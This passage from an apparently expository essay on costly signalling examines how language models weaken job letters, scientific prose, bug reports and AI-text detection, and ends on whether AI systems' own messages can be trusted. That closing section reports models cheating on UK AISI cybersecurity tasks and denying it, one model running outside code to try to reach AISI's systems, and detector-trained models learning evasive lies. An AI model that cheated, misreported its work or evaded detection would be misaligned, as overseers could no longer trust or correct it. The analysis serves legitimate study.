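| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation of reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for each point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None |

The second row understates the change, because scores had also become more spread out. The value of an extra point fell by almost two thirds. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer use the difference to predict who would do the job well.

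The reason is that a high score stopped being a sign of effort. Before ChatGPT, the same worker scored higher on proposals they spent longer writing, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with five stars. Time spent still predicted good work in 2024. But proposals written with the website's tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer scored slightly lower.

Employers noticed quickly. Before ChatGPT, three extra points raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the website introduced its own tool. Given this timing, a gradual shift in the kinds of jobs employers posted is unlikely to explain the change.

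### What if the signal disappeared?

Nobody observes workers' true ability, so these figures do not show how much hiring has suffered. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT. They assumed, as Spence did, that abler workers find it easier to put effort into a signal. They then worked out what ability and costs would make each worker's actual price and effort that worker's best choice. They estimated that the correlation between tailoring and ability was 0.55, and that employers would have paid $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher.

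In a simulation of the same market without proposals, employers could choose only by price, reputation, country and time of arrival. They hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers lost out partly because they tended to need higher pay, which hurt their chances when price mattered more.

These two figures describe a market in which the signal has vanished entirely, not the market after ChatGPT, when tailoring was still worth $15 per standard deviation. The model also defines ability as whatever workers reveal through their effort on proposals, so removing proposals was bound to hurt high-ability workers. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that the direction of the result was predictable and stress its size.

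In the simulation, workers' and employers' combined gains from the market fell by only 1%. Workers' gains fell by 4%, while employers' rose by less than 1%. Employers hired less able workers but paid them about 5% less, and workers no longer spent time on proposals.

Data from the real market only partly fit the simulation. The average winning price did fall by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but employers gave price no more weight than before. The share of jobs that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%, perhaps because each job attracted 63 applications instead of 29.

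### A smaller test with a clearer comparison

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the same website over eight months of 2023, before and after it launched its writing tool. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with workers who could not. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job description. The data include 5.5 million letters, and workers used the tool for about 17% of those sent after the launch.

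The link between tailoring and callbacks, where an employer contacts an applicant for a private conversation, weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79%. Both declines are larger than one might expect from the tool's modest use.

Cui and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which the tool adds the same amount to the quality of every letter written with it. If every applicant used it, employers could subtract that amount, and letters would be as informative as before. Letters become less informative when only some applicants use the tool, because an employer who reads a good letter cannot tell whether it comes from a strong worker or from a weaker one who used the tool.

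The model can be compared with the data. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. If 17% of letters get such a boost at random, their variance rises by

0.17 × 0.83 × 1.36² = 0.26

as a share of the original variance. The slope of the line that predicts a worker's productivity from the letter then falls to 1/1.26 of its old value, a drop of about a fifth. The other causes of the 51% fall could include ChatGPT itself, which workers could use without the website knowing, and a more general distrust of well-tailored letters. Weaker writers also gained more from the tool, which the model leaves out. The best writers' letters improved 27% less than the worst writers' did.

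Most workers sent the machine's draft within a minute. Those who spent longer editing were more likely to get an offer, even when each worker's applications were compared only with one another. Workers may have edited more when a job suited them, so the editing may not have caused the offers. Still, Galdin and Silbert found that extra time slightly lowered the tailoring scores of machine-written proposals, so employers seem to have responded to something in these letters that neither study's score captures.

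### Better letters, but no more interviews

Recruiters for permanent jobs read more slowly than freelance employers, who choose among strangers in minutes, and they look for different things. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested the effect on such recruiters in two experiments for *Labor market signals* (2026), which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted that February.

In one study, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Half of the students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the chosen company then graded each letter and CV without knowing about the experiment. Letters from students with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, with the largest gains among the weakest letters, but students with ChatGPT were not detectably more likely to get an interview.

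ChatGPT improved the letters' introductions and closings, the parts that mattered least to recruiters. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity, and neither improved measurably, even though students asked for help with motivation. The tool cut language errors by more than a third, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. With only 137 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on interviews. The students also used GPT-3.5, an early model that current ones far surpass.

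In the second experiment, 401 recruiters, most of them in the UK, each graded five of these letters. Some had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Others knew which letters those were. They did not mark down letters written with ChatGPT, but they gave higher grades to strong letters that they knew a student had written alone, and were more willing to interview the students who wrote them.

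When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the letters, it consistently gave higher marks to those it had helped write. Galdin and Silbert also used a language model to score the Freelancer.com proposals, and it might have scored machine-written ones too highly. But their model agreed with a human reader about as closely as two human readers agreed with each other, and Cui and colleagues found a similar decline by counting shared words.

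### Who gains?

All three studies conclude that letters now carry less information, but they differ on who benefits. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the least able workers gain and the most able lose. Cui and colleagues find that workers who used the tool got more callbacks, at least for the first two months, but the tool's effect on offers was too uncertain to judge. In the Dutch experiment, weaker applicants wrote better letters but gained nothing by it, and the applicants most likely to benefit were strong writers who could show that they had worked alone.

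The studies disagree partly about who counts as weak. Galdin and Silbert infer ability from workers' prices and effort, Cui and colleagues look at how well workers tailored letters before the tool arrived, and the Dutch experiment ranks applicants by the grade of their letter. A good programmer who writes poor English could be strong by the first measure but weak by the other two, and for them a writing tool removes a misleading signal.

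The amount of competition also differed. Cui and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with rivals who did not, so users took some of their extra callbacks from those rivals. That advantage would have disappeared if everyone had used the tool. The Dutch recruiters, by contrast, graded each applicant separately and could invite as many as they liked.

Employers may have lost little. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. Abbas Nejad and colleagues used their results in a model where the best workers belong at the best firms, and estimated that language models reduce matching efficiency by up to 0.8%. This is close to the 1% loss in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, although the two models make quite different assumptions.

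Workers with a good record may also gain. Past reviews became 5% better at predicting callbacks after the website launched its tool, but no better at predicting offers. Galdin and Silbert, studying a later period, found a much larger rise, from $28 to $46 per standard deviation of reputation. Some of that rise may reflect a change in who applied, because the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site grew from 13% to 21%.

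A review is harder to manufacture than a letter because another employer has to write it after the worker has done a job. Reviews also predicted five-star results before and after ChatGPT's release. But newcomers have no reviews, and a good letter was one of their few ways to compete with established workers. *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, a Tuck School of Business article about Galdin and Silbert's research, predicts that work experience will matter more as eloquence matters less.

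### When a cheaper signal tells more

The last row of the schooling table shows a tool that helps only high types. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) worked out when a similar tool would make a signal more informative, and then found a possible case.

In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort, the sender's expertise, a boost from AI and some random noise. The boost varies from person to person. Everyone makes the same effort in equilibrium, so effort does not help the receiver tell people apart. Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, half of the variation in pitches comes from expertise, and a receiver can infer half of the variation in expertise from them. With AI, the proportion is

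(1 + *c*)² / (4 + 2*c*)

where *c* is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive when experts gain more from AI and negative when they gain less.

| Who gains more from AI? | *c* | Variation in expertise that a pitch reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, by a lot | −1.2 | 2.5%, and better pitches come from worse senders |
| Non-experts | −0.5 | 8% |
| Neither | 0 | 25% |
| Experts | 1 | 67% |

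Even a boost unrelated to expertise halves what the receiver can learn, because it adds a second kind of noise. AI makes the pitch more informative than before only if *c* is above about 0.62.

Cowgill and colleagues then ran an experiment with 343 people who wrote pitches and 801 who judged them. Some writers applied for jobs in data science or management consulting, and others sought investment for a business in retail or education. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they had not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. The judges, who had hired or invested in the field, knew which pitches involved ChatGPT and estimated how likely each writer was to have real experience.

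ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4% to 9%. It also made them 6% to 9% more interested in costlier evidence, such as a background check on an applicant or market research on a business idea. Non-experts gained slightly more from the tool than experts, though the difference could be due to chance.

The pattern reversed among writers from non-English-speaking countries. Experts gained more than non-experts, and judges became better at telling them apart. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that knowing a field's English terms helped experts question ChatGPT and improve its drafts. If so, the advantage may fade as models get better at working in other languages. Every writer used ChatGPT on a second draft, so the experiment cannot fully separate the tool's effect from the effect of revising.

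### Polished prose in science

In the first row of that table, the signal's meaning has reversed, so receivers should think less of someone who sends a better-looking one. This may have happened in scientific writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and found that language models had reversed the relationship between complex writing and the quality of a paper.

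According to *LLMs’ impact on science*, a news report on the research, the researchers measured quality by whether a paper later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Among papers written without a language model, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in one. Papers written with a language model generally had more complex prose but were less likely to be published.

Complex prose may once have been a sign of care or experience, much as a tailored proposal was a sign of effort. If researchers with weaker papers rely most on the tool, complex prose becomes a sign of heavy use, and so of a weaker paper. That would explain a reversal in what complex prose signals, whereas a tool that helped everyone equally would not. But publication is an imperfect measure of quality, because reviewers who dislike machine-sounding prose might reject sound papers. The researchers who adopt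 these tools may also differ from others in ways unrelated to writing.

The tools also increased the number of papers. After researchers began drafting with language models, their output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) had earlier analysed changes in word use across 1.1 million papers. They estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024, and up to 9% of papers in mathematics and in *Nature* journals.

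A reversed signal is unlikely to last. Once authors learn that ornate prose counts against them, they can just as easily ask the same tool for plain prose. Editors would then learn little from either style. They would have to read the science itself or, if they lacked the time, judge by the author's name and university. Judging that way would put unknown researchers at the same disadvantage as newcomers on Freelancer.com.

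### Bug reports that are easier to write than to check

Readers of a security report can test whether the flaw is real, so they do not have to judge the report by its style. But testing takes time, and there were fewer reports to test when they were hard to write.

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, used to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Language models made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could return the next day under a new name. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, citing "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice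 quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

Reports can overwhelm their readers while remaining honest on average. Suppose a report takes three hours to check, and overlooking a real flaw does as much harm as losing 100 hours. Reports are then worth checking if more than about 3% describe real flaws. If 20 arrive each month and five are real, checking them takes 60 hours. If machines raise the number to 200, of which ten are real, each report is still worth checking, but checking them all takes 600 hours. A small team of volunteers would have to leave most of them unread and would miss some real flaws.

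AI also helped people find real flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Stenberg says that since about March 2026, the team has received a chaotic volume of high-quality reports instead of a flood of worthless ones. The tools have become better at both finding and describing flaws, so a detailed report again suggests that there is something to fix, though the team still has to check every one.

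## Can detectors, labels or new costs restore trust in machine-made signals?

Good cover letters became less informative once weak applicants could produce them as easily as strong applicants could. A remedy can make such a signal useful again only if it burdens fakers more than honest people. Detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, can do this if they catch most fakers without flagging honest writers.

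### How detectors recognise machine text

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one, usually a likely one, so its text tends to contain fewer surprising words than a person's. Some detectors run a passage through a language model and measure how predictable each word is. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) describes several refinements, including DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a passage and checks how much less probable it becomes. The drop tends to be larger for machine text than for human text, because the machine's original wording was already close to a peak of probability.

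Hadad and colleagues compared machine and human texts using gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks a text more if its patterns recur. Machine texts shrank more than human texts of about the same length, roughly 480 words, and the gap grew after about 20 sentences. The gap was smaller in short, scattered social media posts, which contain too few words for the pattern to show clearly.

Commercial detectors such as Pangram are neural networks trained on many examples of human and machine writing. General-purpose language models can now match them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the entirely machine-made texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly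 flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports that Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 machine texts.

These figures are far better than those for human lie-catchers, but they include only one error in 9,687, so the true error rate could plausibly be five times as high. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Nobody could verify who wrote them, so some of the flagged articles may have been machine-written.

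### What a flag is worth

A detector's flag is stronger evidence when machine text is common. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, it flags 180 of them and 8 of the 800 human texts, so 96% of its flags are correct. If only 10 are machine-written, it flags 9 of them and about 10 human texts, so only 48% of its flags are correct. The table shows this percentage for this detector and two more accurate ones.

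| Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | A fifth of texts are machine-written | One in a hundred | One in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 96% | 48% | 8% |
| 97% | 0.5% | 98% | 66% | 16% |
| 97% | 0.01% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

When machine text is rare, reducing false alarms matters much more than catching the last few machine texts. If a university thinks that punishing an innocent student does 19 times as much harm as letting a guilty one go, it should act on flags only if more than 95% of them are correct. The first detector meets that standard when 20% of essays are machine-written, but not when 1% are.

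### Detectors and honest helpers

Many texts are partly human and partly machine-made, so Desai and colleagues tested separately whether models could tell who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate of the 72 models tested, identified the prose as machine-made 81% of the time. When people wrote up a model's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as machine-made 98% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon.

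Commercial detectors also do worse on mixed texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave an "AI" verdict to essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones, GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two detectors on 1,000 articles, counting GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. They disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram flagged machine text and GPTZero did not.

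Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested whether detectors flag authors who use a language model only to improve their wording. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15 in the sample. After a model reworked the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The model's instructions allowed it to do more than correct grammar, so some universities might forbid such help. Students at universities that allow it would risk punishment despite following the rules.

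Karr and colleagues found that people who disguised machine text to evade detectors were less likely to be flagged than authors who had merely polished their own work. If flags lead to punishment, honest editors will be punished more often than deliberate deceivers, which is the opposite of what an honest signal needs.

The risk also varies by subject. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. More theologians may have used AI, but detectors also gave higher scores to texts with many long or academic words, so some theologians may have been flagged because of their vocabulary.

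Honest people can also lose their anonymity. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. Reviewers who expect authors to identify them have a reason to soften honest criticism.

### Watermarks

A company can make its model's text easier to recognise by building a hidden pattern into it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number decides between them. With a *statistical watermark*, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. Over many sentences the model still uses both words about as often as before, so readers notice nothing. But anyone with the key can work out which word the key favoured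 in each place and count how often the text matches.

Suppose a watermarking key favours one of two possible words at each of 100 places in a passage. Ordinary text matches the key in about 50 of them by chance. Watermarked text matches in about 65 rather than all 100, because the key doesn't determine the choice where one word is much better than the other. If the detector reports a watermark at 62 matches or more, it wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary passages and catches about 77% of watermarked ones. With 200 such places and a threshold of 117, it still wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary passages but catches about 98% of watermarked ones.

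OpenAI's watermark detector also worked better on longer passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target of 1% false alarms, it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those of roughly 300 words. Detection was much worse for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Companies can reduce false alarms by requiring closer agreement with the key, but they then miss more watermarked passages.

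A watermark shows that a particular company's model probably contributed to a text, but not how much. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with text marked as AI-generated. Anthropic replied in effect that proofreading changes too few words for the watermark to be detected reliably, but confirmed that translations carry it, because Claude chooses every word.

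The absence of a detectable watermark proves much less than its presence. A person may have written the text, or a model may have written it and the text is too short or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected. The model may also have used a different key or no watermark. Suppose half of 1,000 texts are machine-made, and 300 of those 500 carry a watermark that the detector can find. Of the 700 texts without a detectable watermark, 200, or 29%, are still machine-made. If only 100 machine-made texts carried a detectable watermark, the figure would be 44%, only slightly below the 50% among all the texts.

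Watermarks do little to deter anyone set on passing off machine text as their own, because they can rewrite the text or use a model that leaves no mark. Watermarks mainly identify people who did not try to hide anything and careless cheats.

### Signed records of origin

Images and other files can carry a *content credential*, a signed note about where the file came from. Companies that make cameras, editing software and AI models use a common standard, C2PA, for these notes. The company signs the note with a secret digital key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a signed note or alter one unnoticed.

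Signing costs an honest company almost nothing and forging a signature is practically impossible, so a signature is close to an index. But it guarantees only that the holder of the key made the statement, not that the statement is true. For example, a camera with a genuine credential can photograph a staged scene.

A file can lose its credential when someone copies or converts it. OpenAI puts both a credential and a watermark in its images because the credential holds more information and the watermark is more likely to survive. A missing record is weak evidence of deception while many honest people have none to show. For example, an honest seller of a used car may never have had a mechanic's report.

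### What European law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The code is voluntary and sets out ways to meet the legal duty.

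Those who publish the material have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The policy institute CEPA notes an exception for content that has had genuine human review or editorial control. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a publisher can therefore run an entirely AI-written article without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread may carry a hidden mark.

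Companies have applied the rules differently. Anthropic chose to watermark text worldwide. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark text for eligible ChatGPT users in the EU, and that business customers elsewhere could switch the watermark on. Because of the risk of errors, OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its detector. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

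Most readers therefore cannot check the marks that the law requires, so for now the marks cannot affect what they believe. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise…* (Byrne, 2026) was published on 2 December, the day the transitional period ended. It quotes Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who proposed this kind of watermark in 2022, who was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

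### Labels that punish disclosure

A visible label may harm the people who use it honestly. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers judged news headlines labelled as AI-generated to be less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. In another experiment, people judged identical advertisements more critically when a label attributed them to AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites the Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli, who points to evidence that engagement falls significantly once people know that AI made something.

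If disclosure is voluntary, this distrust encourages people to hide their use of AI. Suppose a columnist would lose 10% of readers by admitting to using AI, and 50% if someone exposed undisclosed use. Disclosure is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is more than one in five. If readers reacted less severely to the label, disclosure would be worthwhile at a lower risk of exposure. Compulsory labels help only if someone can detect the publishers who leave them out.

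Readers can't tell whether a claim is true just from knowing who or what wrote it, because a model can summarise a report correctly and a person can lie about it without help. They would still be right to discount text labelled as machine-written if such text were less accurate on average.

Zhang and colleagues tested a display that showed how much evidence supported a text. Without it, 81 participants could not tell true summaries from fluent fabrications. They rated the fabrications slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. With an idealised version of the display that was always right, they rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher than the fabrications.

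The working version was much less useful. It searched the web for support for each claim and checked whether the model answered consistently when asked repeatedly. Given one true and one false answer, it would have scored the true one higher only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It failed on popular misconceptions because many web pages support them. Readers can use reliable evidence when they have it, but supplying it automatically is still difficult.

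Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, built a detector for deceit rather than machine authorship. They collected 164 job advertisements that had led workers into forced labour and 300 from legitimate employers. They reasoned that exploiters can easily copy familiar job titles but would struggle to match legitimate employers' vocabulary, images and knowledge of the work. Given one deceptive and one legitimate advertisement, their models gave the deceptive one a higher risk score 87% to 97% of the time, depending on the kind of cue used.

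The most useful cues included how readable the text was and whether it mentioned visa sponsorship. But anti-slavery charities gathered the deceptive advertisements between April 2022 and April 2024, and language models have since made it easy for exploiters to write well too. Cues that depend on the employer's real business may stay useful for longer, as may checking that the employer and the job are real.

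### Computational postage

If writing a message no longer takes effort, receivers could require another kind of effort. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this for email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. The puzzle would depend on the message and the recipient, so a sender could not reuse the answer.

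Suppose each puzzle takes ten seconds. Someone who sends 50 emails a day uses about eight minutes of computing time and may never notice. A spammer sending a million a day needs 116 computers working around the clock. Later writers called this use of computing time *computational postage*.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004) that spammers could solve the puzzles on hijacked computers. With 10,000 of them, a spammer could send 86 million messages a day. Making the puzzle 100 times harder would cut this to 864,000, but a club with one computer would then need almost six days to email a newsletter to 500 members. Laurie and Clayton used data from a large internet provider to argue that any puzzle hard enough to stop spam would also stop many legitimate senders.

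Postage at best costs honest senders and cheats the same, so it can separate them only if honest senders gain more from each message. That may be true when the cheats are bulk advertisers, who earn a tiny fraction of a cent from the average message, but not when they are fraudsters who choose their victims carefully and expect to make $5 per message. Because puzzles take computing power, they are easiest for senders who have plenty of it, including anyone equipped to produce machine-written messages in bulk.

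### Fees, deposits and caps

Charging money instead of computing time avoids the problem of hijacked machines, but a flat fee still doesn't depend on whether the message is true. For example, bug reports overwhelmed the maintainers of curl. Suppose getting a report read is worth $10 to any sender, because it might bring recognition. Suppose also that careful researchers are right about a flaw 80% of the time, and people who submit whatever a machine produces are right 2% of the time. Both groups would send reports if the fee were $5, and neither would if it were $15.

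Maintainers could instead require a $15 deposit and return it if the flaw is real. Careful researchers would lose it one time in five, at an average cost of $3 per report, and would still send reports. The others would lose it 98% of the time, at an average cost of $14.70, and would stop. Any deposit between about $10.20 and $50 would separate the two groups. Like the guarantee on a used car, a deposit costs honest senders little because they usually get it back.

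Deposits have drawbacks too. A beginner who is honest but right only one time in five would lose an average of $12 per report and stay away. Some researchers could not spare the money. Senders must also trust the maintainers, who would gain $15 by rejecting a valid report. Maintainers could reduce beginners' losses and their own incentive to reject valid reports by returning the deposit for any report made in good faith, but judging good faith is harder than testing whether a flaw is real.

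A cap limits how many messages each person can send, so each one uses up part of a scarce allowance. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. It had received more than 40 from one person in a single round and was concerned that AI tools would make such numbers common.

Imagine 100 researchers who can each use AI to write 20 applications. Half have three good ideas each, and the rest have none. Without a cap, reviewers would have to read 2,000 applications to find 150 good ones. With a cap of six each, researchers with good ideas would still send those first. Reviewers would find the same 150 good applications among only 600, raising the proportion of good ones from 7.5% to 25%.

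The cap makes researchers choose among their own ideas, which they can judge better than anyone else. But it does not stop researchers with no good ideas, who lose nothing by filling their six places with weak ones and together would still send 300 applications. It also harms an unusually productive researcher with ten good ideas, who has to leave out four.

Caps on submissions work only if people cannot get a new allowance by changing their name. Universities submit grant applications on behalf of researchers they employ, so a false identity would be hard to maintain. But anyone can open a new account to report a bug, as curl's banned users did. To enforce a cap, an open project would have to verify identities, which would drive away some honest people who need anonymity.

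### Tests and interviews

Employers can also watch applicants work instead of relying on what they send. A machine cannot stand in for the applicant in a supervised test, so a weak applicant would have to learn the skill to pass reliably. Learning it takes far more effort than asking a model for a better letter, and an applicant who has learned it is no longer weak.

Testing takes time, so employers used letters to decide whom to interview. Interviewing 200 applicants for half an hour each would take 100 hours. Suppose half of them are able, and the employer first sets a short supervised exercise that 80% of able applicants and 10% of weak ones pass. Of the 90 who pass, 80 are able, and interviewing all 90 takes 45 hours. The employer loses 20 able applicants, some of whom may have been nervous. Anyone who cannot travel or take time off work may not sit the exercise.

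Interviews are useful for written work as well. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities look at students' drafts and ask them to explain the work instead of relying on a detector's score. A student who developed the argument can usually explain why it takes the form it does, but one who handed in a machine's essay would have to study it first. The interviewer should judge the answers and ignore signs of nervousness, which are a poor guide to honesty.

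A test without AI shows whether someone can write or program unaided, which may matter little in a job where everyone uses a language model. To find out how well applicants would do that job, employers could supervise them while they use a model.

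## When can an AI system's own messages be trusted?

Many AI systems now send messages that no person wrote or checked. A coding agent reports that its program works, a shopping agent tells a seller what its customer will pay, and a chatbot gives medical advice. The AI system is the signaller, and the receiver may be a person or another AI system. The hidden fact may be whether the program works, what the agent will do next or how good the advice is.

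### What a lie costs and who pays for it

A language model uses about as much computing to write a false sentence as a true one of the same length. Writing "all tests pass" costs a tiny fraction of a cent whether or not they do, so the sentence has no differential cost. But a model that cannot program will struggle to write a program that passes a hard set of tests, provided it cannot change the tests or find the answers.

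*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Most did not admit it when asked. AISI describes its counts as lower bounds because the program that looked for cheating may have missed some. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

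Asking a model whether it cheated is of limited use. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks, admits it in six of those cases, and denies cheating on the other 94 tasks. Fourteen of those denials are false, so a denial lowers the chance that it cheated only from 20% to about 15%. An admission is much stronger evidence, as long as models rarely confess to cheating they have not done.

The owner of the used-car lot gains from a lie and also pays the fine, but with an AI system, one party may gain while another bears the penalty. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a coat is waterproof when it isn't, the customer loses money, the shop may have to give a refund, and the company that developed the model may lose business. The copy of the model that wrote the message has no money or business to lose. A penalty can still make the shop's messages more honest by giving the shop a reason to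 choose a better model or the developer a reason to train one.

Reputation can attach to a model version, which may run in millions of copies at once, or to a single running copy. Copies of one version have had the same training, so a lie by one is evidence about the others. Suppose a version misleads users in one conversation in 1,000, and users discover 1% of these lies. At the same rates, a human adviser who has 1,000 conversations a year would be caught about once a century, while a version that has ten million a day would be caught about 100 times a day. If users pooled their complaints, they would soon learn how far to trust it.

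A version's record is still an imperfect guide. Companies give the same version different instructions and tools, so a model that is accurate as a tutor may exaggerate as a salesperson. A new version may also behave differently under the same name. A record for a single copy is useful only if others can recognise that copy later, and an operator can delete a copy with a bad record and start another. Asking several copies is a poor way to get a second opinion, because their shared training can lead them to the same wrong answer.

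### Training as punishment

Developers can penalise lies while they train a model by reinforcement learning, which favours answers with higher scores. Suppose a lie gains 1 point if a detector misses it and loses 4 if the detector catches it, while an honest answer scores 0. Lying scores worse than honesty on average if the detector catches more than 20% of lies, the same threshold as for a human cheat who faces an equivalent fine.

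A penalty for false messages during training can make a model honest even if the model does not anticipate it, because training changes the model itself, much as natural selection changes animals. A speed camera, by contrast, slows drivers because they expect a fine. The training penalty ends when training does, so the model's later messages are honest only if the disposition to honesty lasts.

With this method, training can reward lies that the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches 90% of blunt lies but only 10% of evasive ones, which mislead through careful wording. The table shows the average score for each kind of answer.

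| Answer | Share caught | Score if the penalty is 4 | Score if the penalty is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | – | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt lie | 90% | −3.5 | −17.9 |
| Evasive lie | 10% | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Lie the detector never catches | 0% | +1 | +1 |

With a penalty of 4, training discourages blunt lies and encourages evasive ones. A penalty of 20 discourages both, but no penalty can discourage a lie that the detector never catches. A larger penalty also does more damage when the detector wrongly flags an honest answer.

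*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes experiments in which training with a lie detector sometimes made models honest and sometimes taught them to evade the detector. The detector recognised lies in slang, foreign languages and verse. But it gave much lower lie scores to some of a trained model's false answers, which used evasive language or partial truths. The paper concludes that such training is safest when the detector is highly accurate and the developer keeps the model close to one that is already honest.

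Training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest or better at evading the detector, and either effect can reduce the number of lies detected. Suppose the detector caught 90 lies in 1,000 answers before training and nine afterwards. The model may now tell only ten lies, of which the detector catches 90%, or it may tell 90 evasive lies, of which the detector catches 10%. To find out which, the developer needs to check the answers with another method that was not used in training.

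### An adviser that adds its bias

Shared interest could keep an AI system's messages honest even if lying cost nothing. To see what models do when interests differ, Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight of them in the position of the minister's adviser, who always wants to spend a little more than the minister does. In each of 39,569 calls, they told a model the true value, the size of its bias and the rule for its payoff, and asked for one message.

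The researchers then fitted a statistical receiver to the recorded messages to estimate the true value from each one. They scored the messages from 0 (no information about the true value) to 1 (complete information). The averages exclude one model, Llama-3.3-70B, because too many of its replies broke the required format.

| Bias | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
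|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

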